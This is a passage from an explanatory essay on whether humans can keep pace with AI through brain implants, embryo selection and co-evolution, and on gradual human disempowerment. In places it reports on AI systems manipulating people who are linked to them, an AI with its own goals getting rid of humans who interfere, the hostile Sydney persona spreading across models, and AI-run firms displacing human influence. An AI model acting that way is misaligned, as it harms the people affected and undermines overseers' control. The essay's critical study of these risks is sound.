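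Even Paradromics, a company that sells implants, accepts the slow estimate. In an essay on Zheng and Meister's work, it says that if human behaviour stays below 100 bits per second, a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything she wanted to do over a 1959 telephone modem. It suggests that people's thinking may be the part that most needs replacing.

### Getting information into the brain

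Merging with AI also requires a fast channel from computers to the brain. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares object that people already have one, since screens deliver information from the internet to their brains and the visual system is good at absorbing it. If an implant delivered the text of a book to the brain, the reader would still have to understand it.

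Musk plays podcasts at 1.5 times normal speed, or at double speed if he is paying attention. So people can take in speech somewhat faster than others produce it, but few would try to follow a podcast at 20 times normal speed, even though any phone could play it. Musk also admits that having to squeeze an idea into a few words can be useful because it makes people work out what matters, and he expects them to become more long-winded with a faster connection.

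An implant could do better than a screen only if it delivered knowledge in the form the brain uses, and nobody knows what that form is. A computer file means the same thing on any machine that can open it, but a memory of Paris depends on connections that one person's brain built over years, and another person's brain has different ones. Neuralink's engineers already face a simple version of this problem, because an electrode that picks up "move right" in one patient may pick up something else in the next.

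Physical skills are even harder to copy from one brain to another. Jiang uses the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and thousands of hours of hearing her own mistakes. Copying her brain activity into a beginner would send commands meant for someone else's hands. Brain stimulation might still help the beginner learn faster, for example by giving clearer feedback on errors.

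Brain-computer interfaces can write simple sensations to the brain. Jiang cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation gave a user a sense of touch and improved control of a robotic arm. Neuralink is developing an implant called Blindsight that would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people, and Musk hopes later versions will let them see infrared or radar. That would be a new ability, but a sighted person can already get most of it from an infrared camera with a screen.

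### Who would do the thinking?

Even if the first two premises are true and engineers build a perfect connection, the third premise, that the person would then share in the AI's abilities, still needs an explanation. In most versions, merging seems to mean using an AI without having to type.

A lawyer who drafts contracts with an AI might spend 30 minutes of each hour thinking, 20 reading and 10 typing. An implant that made typing instant and doubled her reading speed would let her do the same work in 40 minutes, and many law firms would pay for that. But she would still spend 30 of those minutes thinking, and a version of the AI that can do the thinking in a few seconds will leave her as far behind as before.

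In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, the researcher Carl Shulman (2023) argues that people's ability to keep up with AI is limited by how fast they think, not how fast they communicate. Once AI speeds up AI research, he expects enhancement to let people keep up for a few weeks or months at most. The machine half of a human-AI hybrid would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the hybrid was basically an AI system. He also doubts that implants can greatly raise an adult's intelligence, because many of the differences between people arise while the brain is developing.

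niplav adds that a faster connection gives only a constant advantage. If an implant makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the benefit disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. At the pace of 2026, that might take months, while a better implant needs new hardware, another trial and another operation.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare using brain-computer interfaces to keep up with AI to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse that can outrun a racing car may be possible in principle, but the technology for it would arrive long after the car. They think the technology for people to match a superintelligence would likewise arrive long after the superintelligence. If a person could control ten computers with her mind, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

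Comparison with superintelligence may be too demanding a test, since an implant might still help people stay useful alongside AI that is only somewhat better than they are. But the chess teams and radiologists described earlier suggest that people's usefulness would then depend on knowing when to overrule the AI, and faster communication doesn't improve that judgement.

In reply, Musk suggests that people could contribute as a "source of will" rather than through their intelligence. He compares this to the brain, where the cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system but works mostly to satisfy it. AI might do the same for the whole person.

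The idea that an AI could serve a person as the cortex serves the limbic system is attractive, but it gives up the claim that people would stay competitive. The limbic system doesn't keep up with the cortex. The cortex serves it because the two evolved together in one body and neither can survive alone. Nothing comparable ties an AI to the person it is connected to. If developers can build an AI that reliably serves people, it can do so through a keyboard, and if they can't, connecting it to a brain won't make it reliable. niplav also points out that an AI with goals of its own would have a reason to get rid of a human who could interfere with them.

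### Telling AI what people want

BCIs might still help make AI safe, even if they can't keep people competitive. An AI could show someone a series of possible outcomes while an implant recorded how much she liked each one, and then aim for the ones she liked most. This could help because people often know what they want without being able to explain it, and a brain signal might contain some of what they leave out. niplav also suggests that someone with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it was planning something bad.

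One difficulty is that people's reactions can differ from their values. A man on a diet may respond strongly to a cake and still not want anyone to buy it for him. Even he finds it hard to separate what he craves from what he would choose on reflection, and niplav doubts that the brain stores people's ultimate goals separately from their habits and their plans for getting things.

Shulman thinks brain-computer interfaces solve the wrong problem. An AI that is trying to help will understand what people mean when they speak, and it would be especially dangerous to connect a brain to one that isn't. A device that only reads brain signals is safer than one that also writes them, because the AI cannot use it to control the person directly. But the AI would still learn a great deal from it about how to manipulate that person.

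He sees more promise in using brain-computer interfaces to check whether people are telling the truth, which doesn't require anyone to think faster. If American and Chinese leaders could verify that each meant to honour a treaty on AI, they might agree to limits that neither would otherwise trust. The device would have to detect sincerity far more reliably than anything available now, and leaders would have to agree to wear it.

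### Would it still be you?

Even a successful merger with AI might not preserve the person who wanted it. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who replaces more and more of her brain with AI components could end her own life without noticing. Suppose a woman replaces a tenth of her brain each year. After ten years, a being with her name and memories says the procedure went well. If a person is a particular living brain, that being is someone else, and the woman died during the replacement.

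Many people who hope to merge with AI believe instead that a person is a pattern of memories and personality, which could move from neurons to chips. Schneider replies that enhancement is supposed to change the pattern, and a large enough change might end the person on this view too. Copying is also a problem, because if a company put the same pattern into two machines, both would claim to be the woman, and they can't both be right.

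Asking the enhanced person wouldn't settle whether he had survived the merger. After many conversations with Musk, the writer Tim Urban came to believe that a closely connected AI would be him, because its ideas would feel like his own. But they might feel that way even if he hadn't survived. Harrell's implant doesn't raise this worry, since it only passes on what he is trying to say. The worry grows with the share of the thinking that the machine does, so it is greatest for the mergers with the best chance of keeping up with AI.

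Privacy is a more immediate concern. An implant that records enough neurons could pick up words a person considers but decides not to say, or an emotion she would rather hide. Jiang argues that a signal should count as communication only once the user has chosen and confirmed it. That rule protects the user from being misquoted, but confirming slows the device down, so designers who want higher speeds will be tempted to let the software guess.

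Card and colleagues gave Harrell a privacy mode that stops the system from saving his data, which works because he trusts the people who built it. An employee might not have the same trust in a company that supplied her implant. A BCI that could reliably detect whether someone is telling the truth could help verify a treaty, but it would also let a government test its citizens' loyalty. niplav cites earlier work arguing that BCIs could help a totalitarian state last indefinitely.

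## Can biology make people more intelligent in time?

Biology can probably make people more intelligent, but not quickly enough to keep up with AI at its 2026 pace. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pick the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence, which might add a few IQ points. Nobody has yet developed the techniques that might add 50, and children born using them would still need about 20 years to grow up. Those children could help make AI safe only if AI progress stopped or slowed for decades.

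### Competing with AI or deciding what to build

More intelligent people might compete with AI, or they might be better at deciding whether and how to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares support only the second aim. They think enhanced people could not compete with a superintelligence, but in *Why would making humans smarter help?* they argue that such people might solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably want what its developers intend.

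Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers cannot tell a real solution from one that only sounds convincing. Alchemists made this mistake when they thought they could turn lead into gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes by trying again, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. They also expect these people to have ordinary human emotions and concern for others, which nobody can assume of an AI.

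Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, has a more exact target. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls for many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. He stresses that the numbers in his table comparing the methods are made up, so his account of the obstacles to each method is more useful.

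### How much embryo selection adds

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. A company can calculate one for each embryo from an IVF cycle, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over the average embryo is

gain = *m* × 15 × √*v* × √½

- *m* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is about 1.54.
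- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population.
- *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and its square root is the correlation between score and IQ.
- √½ appears because the genetic variance among a couple's embryos is only half that of the population.

Benson-Tilsen cites a polygenic score that explains about 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. If parents select the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the expected gain is about 5.7 IQ points (1.54 × 15 × 0.346 × 0.707).

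| Embryos | Best draw above average (*m*) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.9 |

Having more embryos to choose from soon stops helping much. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, finds that the gains barely grow after about 40 embryos and concludes that large gains need another technique. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos. Older women usually get fewer, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth.

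The gain is also only an average. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated the range of IQs for children chosen from ten embryos using a genetic score that explained 15 per cent of the variance. Even on generous assumptions about how well the parents' IQs narrow the range, 95 per cent of such children would have an IQ between 88 and 125. They also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. Height scores were much more accurate than IQ scores at the time.

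A small average gain matters more across a whole population. If every child in a country gained 5.7 points and the spread stayed the same, the share with an IQ above 145 would roughly triple, from 0.13 to 0.44 per cent. That could greatly benefit science, but almost nobody would have an IQ of 205.

### Estimates since 2014

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Five years later, Karavani and colleagues found that selecting with the polygenic scores then available, which explained about 4 per cent of the variance in IQ, would add only about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They calculated that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained.

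Scores have since improved by roughly that much. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, put the best result for cognitive abilities among unrelated people at 11 per cent. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* gives up to 18 per cent, but this also covers educational outcomes.

Polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. Parents who pass on variants associated with doing well at school may also provide more books and a quieter place to study, so scores partly reflect upbringing. Embryos from the same parents would share that upbringing, so this part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. If the correlation is a third weaker within families, the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls from 5.7 to 3.8 points.

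The size of the reduction is disputed. A newer commercial score explained 16 per cent of the variance on a short reasoning test and was only about an eighth weaker between siblings. That implies a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, or 7 after correcting for the short test's inaccuracy. The company has kept part of its method secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

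Several sources also estimate how much a perfect polygenic score could achieve. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, relies on a large sibling study in which common variants explained at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. Branwen's older *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses a limit of 33 per cent, measured among unrelated people.

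| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, with a score from 2019 | About 4% | 3 points |
| The worked example | 12% | 5.7 points, before any reduction within families |
| The Infinitesimal, with the best possible score | 14% | 6 points |
| Branwen, with the best possible score | 33% | 9 points |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 roughly doubles the 2019 estimate if the scores keep most of their accuracy within families, but it does not change Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. The Infinitesimal adds that a person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

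Parents can already buy such predictions. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes Nucleus Genomics, which predicts height, eye colour and intelligence. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average of the ten, and parents who expect a gain of 14 would be mistaken.

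### Editing embryos and repeating the selection

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the changes pass to later generations. Raising intelligence this way is much harder than preventing a disease caused by one gene, because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Editing also requires more knowledge than embryo selection. A genetic score used for selection can rely on a variant that tends to be inherited alongside the one that affects the brain, but editing that variant would achieve nothing.

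Repeated selection avoids most of the editing by compressing many generations into a few years or less. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the current form of the technique in 2009. It would work like this:

1. Scientists create embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
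4. They repeat the process until the scores are high enough, and then parents have a child from one of the last embryos.

Benson-Tilsen favours a version that selects in cultured cells and makes an embryo only at the end. He calculates that it could raise the score by ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ. He rounds this down to a third, so the child's IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

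This calculation extends the score far beyond the range found in the people whose data scientists used to build it. A variant that helps slightly in an ordinary genome may not help when thousands of others have changed too. The score's weaker correlation within families also matters more here, since a drop of a third would turn 50 points into 33. Side effects would also grow. The Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group behind the 2019 calculation, notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with risks for autism and anorexia. Moving the score by ten standard deviations might change those risks a lot, even if picking the best of ten embryos might change them very little.

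The main obstacle is making a cell that can grow into a healthy child. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes a cell uses, and eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of these marks. Scientists do not yet fully understand how to produce that pattern in cultured human cells. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expects the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm by 2033.

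### Why evolution may not have left easy gains

If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have produced it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, after a story in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse and then a man brilliant. So a drug that is supposed to improve everyone's thinking probably has some drawback, or does something that evolution could not.

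Embryo selection can get around the law because natural selection has limited power. New mutations keep arising, and natural selection removes the slightly harmful ones slowly, so everyone carries many of them. Scientists who choose among embryos can select for a single trait much more strongly than natural selection does.

Some old drawbacks have also stopped mattering. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but most people today can easily afford the extra food. Evolution may also have selected against changes that made people better at mathematics but less likely to raise children. People may accept that trade-off, though parents should want to know about it first.

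### Changing adults and copying brains

Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but would probably achieve less. Most of the brain's growth is over, many of the relevant genes are no longer active, and some cells would not receive the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Scientists would first have to get the editing molecules into a large share of the brain's cells without damaging their DNA.

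Research on adults would also be slow. Embryo selection can draw on existing genetic data from huge numbers of people, while each test of an adult treatment might take a year and produce one result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would help a person with philosophy. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen writes that he would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades.

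Brain emulation would scan a human brain in detail and run a simulation of it on a computer. The simulated person could think faster than a biological one, work as many copies at once and try out changes to her own mind. Emulation is the only one of the five routes that might match AI's speed. But scientists know little about the processes in neurons that last more than about five seconds, which Benson-Tilsen considers essential to thinking.

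He also considers emulation dangerous. Researchers might learn enough to build a powerful artificial mind before they could copy a person accurately. The deeper parts of the brain, which strongly influence what people value, are especially hard to model, so the copy might be clever but have distorted values.

### A generation's delay

| Route | What has to happen first | Further delay |
|---|---|---|
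| Embryo selection | Nothing, since companies already sell it | About 20 years for the child to grow up |
| Germline editing | Scientists learn to make many edits safely, and governments allow it | About 20 years |
| Repeated selection | Scientists make healthy eggs and sperm, or an equivalent, from cultured cells | Some months of selection, then about 20 years |
| Adult gene editing | Scientists learn to reach most brain cells safely | Perhaps years to develop new ways of thinking |
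| Brain emulation | Scientists understand neurons and can scan a brain in enough detail | None, if the copied person is already an expert |

A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. If the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm comes in 2033, and repeated selection is ready immediately, the first children born using it will turn 20 in 2053. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well overtake top experts before 2028.

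Caution could add another generation to the wait. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's work expects doctors to wait until slightly modified children have grown up healthy before they attempt larger changes. That would put gains of even 20 or 30 points about 50 years away. The commenter admits this is a guess, but a careful medical regulator might behave this way.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that these methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks people are too confident that it will. He argues that AI has mostly copied skills from human examples, and that faster coding doesn't speed up the most important research. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 count against the first argument, since no human example contained the answers. The second argument is stronger, because models are still weak at open-ended research.

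How useful enhancement would be depends heavily on how likely AGI is to arrive each year. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive in the next 20 years. At 10 per cent a year, the figure is 12 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is less than one in a thousand. Benson-Tilsen calculates that having a solution ready in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the total risk by about 5 percentage points at a yearly chance of 5 per cent, about 1 point at 10 per cent, and practically nothing at 30 per cent.

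The plan therefore needs slow AI progress or a long pause. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that making people more intelligent is no answer to an AI that might arrive in 2028 or 2032. They think enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem, and could not win a race against AI companies.

A 25-year pause would be much harder to maintain than a five-year one. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Aguirre cites, a given result would need about 9 billion times less computing after 25 years. A ban would presumably slow that improvement, but it would have to slow it enormously for the pause to last.

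### Risks to the children and to everyone else

The medical risks vary with the method. IVF is uncomfortable, expensive and somewhat risky for the mother, and editing adds the risk of changing DNA in the wrong place. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), a study of breast cancer scores, does not recommend using such scores on their own to choose embryos routinely, because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health. There is more reason for caution with intelligence, because an average IQ is not a disease.

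In *Experts debate*, by Collins, Bao and colleagues, Francis Collins objects that future generations cannot consent to germline editing. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a baby cannot consent, but replies that parents could also select for excellent physical and mental health. Nobody consents to the genes they are born with, either. But this plan would create children partly in the hope that they will solve a problem their parents' generation could not, and some of them may want to do something else.

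Unequal access is already a concern. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Public funding could make the service free, but current scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, so it would still help some families more than others. In *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, the Center for Genetics and Society warns of new forms of inequality and a return of eugenics, and notes that more than 40 countries prohibit germline modification.

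Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement should be open to everyone, because fairness requires it and restricting it would cause conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something closer to a selected team. They acknowledge the fear of a power grab, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. That might work for adults, but embryo selection and germline editing happen before anyone can tell whether the person will be altruistic.

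If access is wide and most parents choose embryos for intelligence, others may feel they have to do the same to give their children a fair chance at university. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses the screening companies of encouraging this competition. Demand could be high. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61 per cent of people in one study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

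### Would more intelligent people make AI safer?

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In January 2026, Benson-Tilsen published his own list of such harms in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). He does not believe every item, but says some give him real pause.

His main worry is that intelligence speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Progress in AI research often depends on someone having a difficult idea, so brilliant people could advance it quickly. They would do less to speed up regulation, because today's politicians would still have to understand the danger, negotiate and overcome lobbying. Alignment research would also benefit, but perhaps less than work on more capable AI, where people can divide the work and test their ideas immediately. Some alignment problems may appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

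Benson-Tilsen also fears that countries would quarrel over enhancement and neglect AI, and that the first enhanced generation would form a close community with shared blind spots. Other people might trust that community too much. IQ covers only what psychologists can easily measure. Nobody has a comparable test for wisdom, so parents cannot select for it. He compares greater intelligence without greater wisdom to a three-year-old suddenly having an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He hopes that if enough people are enhanced, some will happen to be wise as well.

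His replies are in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025. One, the "reversal test", is that making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. His list of harms contains a good answer to this argument. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them.

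He also argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Curing a patient, for example, takes an understanding of the body, while cutting her open takes only a knife. He adds that if everyone has access to enhancement, the majority will be better able to restrain the reckless few, and that if millions of geniuses were curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI. This last argument is the weakest, because companies are building AI in the expectation that it will be cheaper than people, available sooner and easy to copy, not because they lack clever employees.

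Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would recognise the danger and stop. One commenter doubts this, pointing out that on a simple estimate about 11 million people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks from AI. Others in the discussion think the number is lower, and many of these people may never have considered the question. Still, that so few work on these risks is some evidence against a plan that relies on intelligence to bring good judgement.

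Even a successful pause might not contain the danger, because inspectors can find a large data centre but not a theorist with an ordinary computer and a new idea. If the enhanced generation is as capable as Benson-Tilsen hopes, one of its members might discover how to build a superintelligence on hardware that no treaty covers. Everyone else's safety would then depend on that person deciding not to build it.

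## Can people and AI develop together without people losing influence?

People and AI are already developing together, but that doesn't guarantee people will keep their influence. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people will need another way to influence these institutions, and nobody has a convincing plan for providing one.

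### What co-evolution means

Human-AI co-evolution is the process in which people and AI systems keep changing each other through feedback. AI changes what people do, and their new behaviour changes AI through data, demand and rules. For example, a chatbot company can train its next model on today's conversations, build more of what customers pay for, and adapt to laws that politicians pass after something goes wrong. Pocket calculators don't fit the definition because, although they changed how people do arithmetic, the sums people entered didn't change the calculators.

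*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) points out that people also co-evolved with printing, radio and television. It argues that the process is now much faster because online services record both their suggestions and people's responses, and can retrain their software with little human oversight.

Their main example is the recommender system, software that suggests songs, products, posts or routes. For a music service, the loop runs like this:

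1. People choose songs, and the service records their choices.
2. The service trains a recommender on those records.
3. The recommender suggests songs, and people play some that they would not otherwise have played.
4. The service records these choices too and retrains the recommender on them.

After one round of recommendations, the records reflect what the service suggested as well as what people like. Suppose 100 listeners like two songs equally, but 55 of them happen to play the first. The service then recommends the first song to everyone. If 30 listeners take the suggestion and the other 70 split evenly, the first song gets 65 plays and the second gets 35. In the service's data, the first song is now nearly twice as popular, although nobody's taste has changed.

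Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of the same loop in policing. Software sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find more crime there because they are looking there, their reports go back into the software, and it keeps sending them to the same places. The simulated pattern of crime ended up unrealistic compared with the historical records. The researchers proposed a fairly simple correction that makes the software less likely to send police back to a district as it takes in the crimes they discover there.

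A loop can also help each user while harming the group, as Branwen argued about navigation apps. In 2017, such apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. In online shops, suggestions based on what similar customers bought may widen the range of products each person buys but narrow the range bought overall, because they steer people towards the same popular products.

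The loop certainly exists, but its long-run effects are poorly understood, partly because few studies measure the whole loop. In an experiment on Twitter, personalised timelines amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties benefited more than left-wing ones. This measured how the recommender affected users, but not how their reactions then changed the recommender. To measure both, researchers would need to know what each person saw before each choice and when the company retrained its software, but companies rarely share such data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that results often contradict each other because researchers use different data and methods.

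Co-evolution need not benefit both sides or make them equal. Cuckoos, for example, are parasites that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. As the hosts get better at spotting foreign eggs, cuckoos evolve eggs that are harder to spot. Each species shapes the other, but only the cuckoo benefits. People who use a recommender system also shape it, but the company that owns it decides what it is for.

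### Becoming one organism

The most radical of the hopeful proposals, by the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025), is *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* It compares people and AI to an archaeon and a bacterium, two microbes that joined long ago to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The microbes came to depend on each other so completely that natural selection began to act on the pair. In a human-AI version, people would supply energy and reproduction, and AI would store information and coordinate. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) mentions some early signs, such as AI's influence on who people choose as partners and their reliance on it for memory and decisions.

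Partners who can only reproduce together have little to gain from destroying each other. But dependence alone is not enough to create such a partnership. Human-AI pairs would have to differ from one another, reproduce as pairs and pass on their traits. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests a simple way to do this, by giving each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Selection could then favour the families with the most helpful combinations.

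That would take many human generations, while developers release new models every few months, so AI would probably change greatly before selection had much effect. The same process might be faster among companies. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey imagines a firm that stores its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, copies the system to a new site and recruits people to work with it. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions.

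Even a successful merger might leave people with little influence. In the merger that produced complex cells, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, noting that in many of life's great transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of organisation emerged. Those benefits to the whole don't resolve the concern that people would lose influence as one of its parts.

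The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is working out how to recognise a merger between humans and AI, not predicting one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a human-AI pair could evolve as a unit without having a single mind.

### Intelligence that grows like a city

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow like a city, with no single mind at the centre. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from better organisation rather than better brains. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. In the next leap, billions of people would work with far more AI agents in constantly changing teams.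 One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many other people in the afternoon.

They also cite research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When these models work through a hard problem, they simulate an argument between several points of view, although their developers rewarded them only for correct answers. Encouraging more of this internal debate made the models more accurate.

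Evans and colleagues want to make such a society safe through its institutions. A court works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. AI agents could also have defined roles, with some checking others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether a ministry's risk assessments were constitutional.

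People can keep their influence in this society only if they hold roles that matter, the auditing systems are independent of the systems they audit, and someone can tell whether the auditors are doing their job. The research on reasoning models doesn't support the claim about people's roles, because the debate takes place inside one model and involves no people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, accepts that varied groups often make better decisions than individuals, but points out that adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve it.

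One of Evans and colleagues' own examples shows the difficulty. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. But his place in it was secure, because only a scribe could keep the accounts.

### Improving each other through research

Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025) propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers build AI that does AI research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them. People and AI would choose problems together, design benchmarks and experiments, analyse errors, and work out safety methods and the values a model should have. Developers would measure how well a model collaborates and train it to do better, as they have already done with coding.

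Weston and Foerster expect people and AI doing research together to make faster progress than AI improving itself, because the two are still good at different things. Past breakthroughs usually combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the AlexNet neural network on the ImageNet collection of pictures, and people found them only after many dead ends. A good AI research partner could shorten the search. Weston and Foerster also expect this approach to be safer, since people could redirect the work at every step.

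The speed argument holds only while people's contributions outweigh the delays they cause. That is still plausible for open-ended research, where METR and Epoch AI found models weak. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people by a large margin on every measure, and think successful co-improvement would end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement is a plan for reaching superintelligence with people involved, and their influence afterwards depends on what they have built into the system.

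Companies would also have to choose this route. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that the leading companies are strongly interested in self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic because he thought both companies were racing towards it and gambling with people's lives.

### Gradual disempowerment

The main objection to all these hopes is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through step-by-step replacement, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because these systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects people more than deliberate steering does, and that it is easy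 to overlook because it has always been there.

A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want.

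Culture has had a similar safeguard. Beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI can now produce ideas and pass them on, so a harmful idea may no longer need healthy human followers to survive. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out the same personality in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI systems can easily reproduce it.

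People could lose influence this way without anyone planning it, even if each AI does exactly what its users ask. A company that insists on human managers loses business to faster rivals, and a country fears losing a war if it keeps human generals in charge. Power in one area can also bring power in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against laws that would stop them.

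Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not show that the danger had passed.

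### A state that no longer needs its citizens

States have needed their citizens in several ways, each of which gives citizens some protection:

| What the state needs | How this protects citizens | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The government gains when people are educated and productive | AI companies pay most of the tax |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or side with protesters | Surveillance and autonomous weapons need few people |
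| Officials and judges | They can question instructions and make exceptions | AI drafts, interprets and applies the rules |

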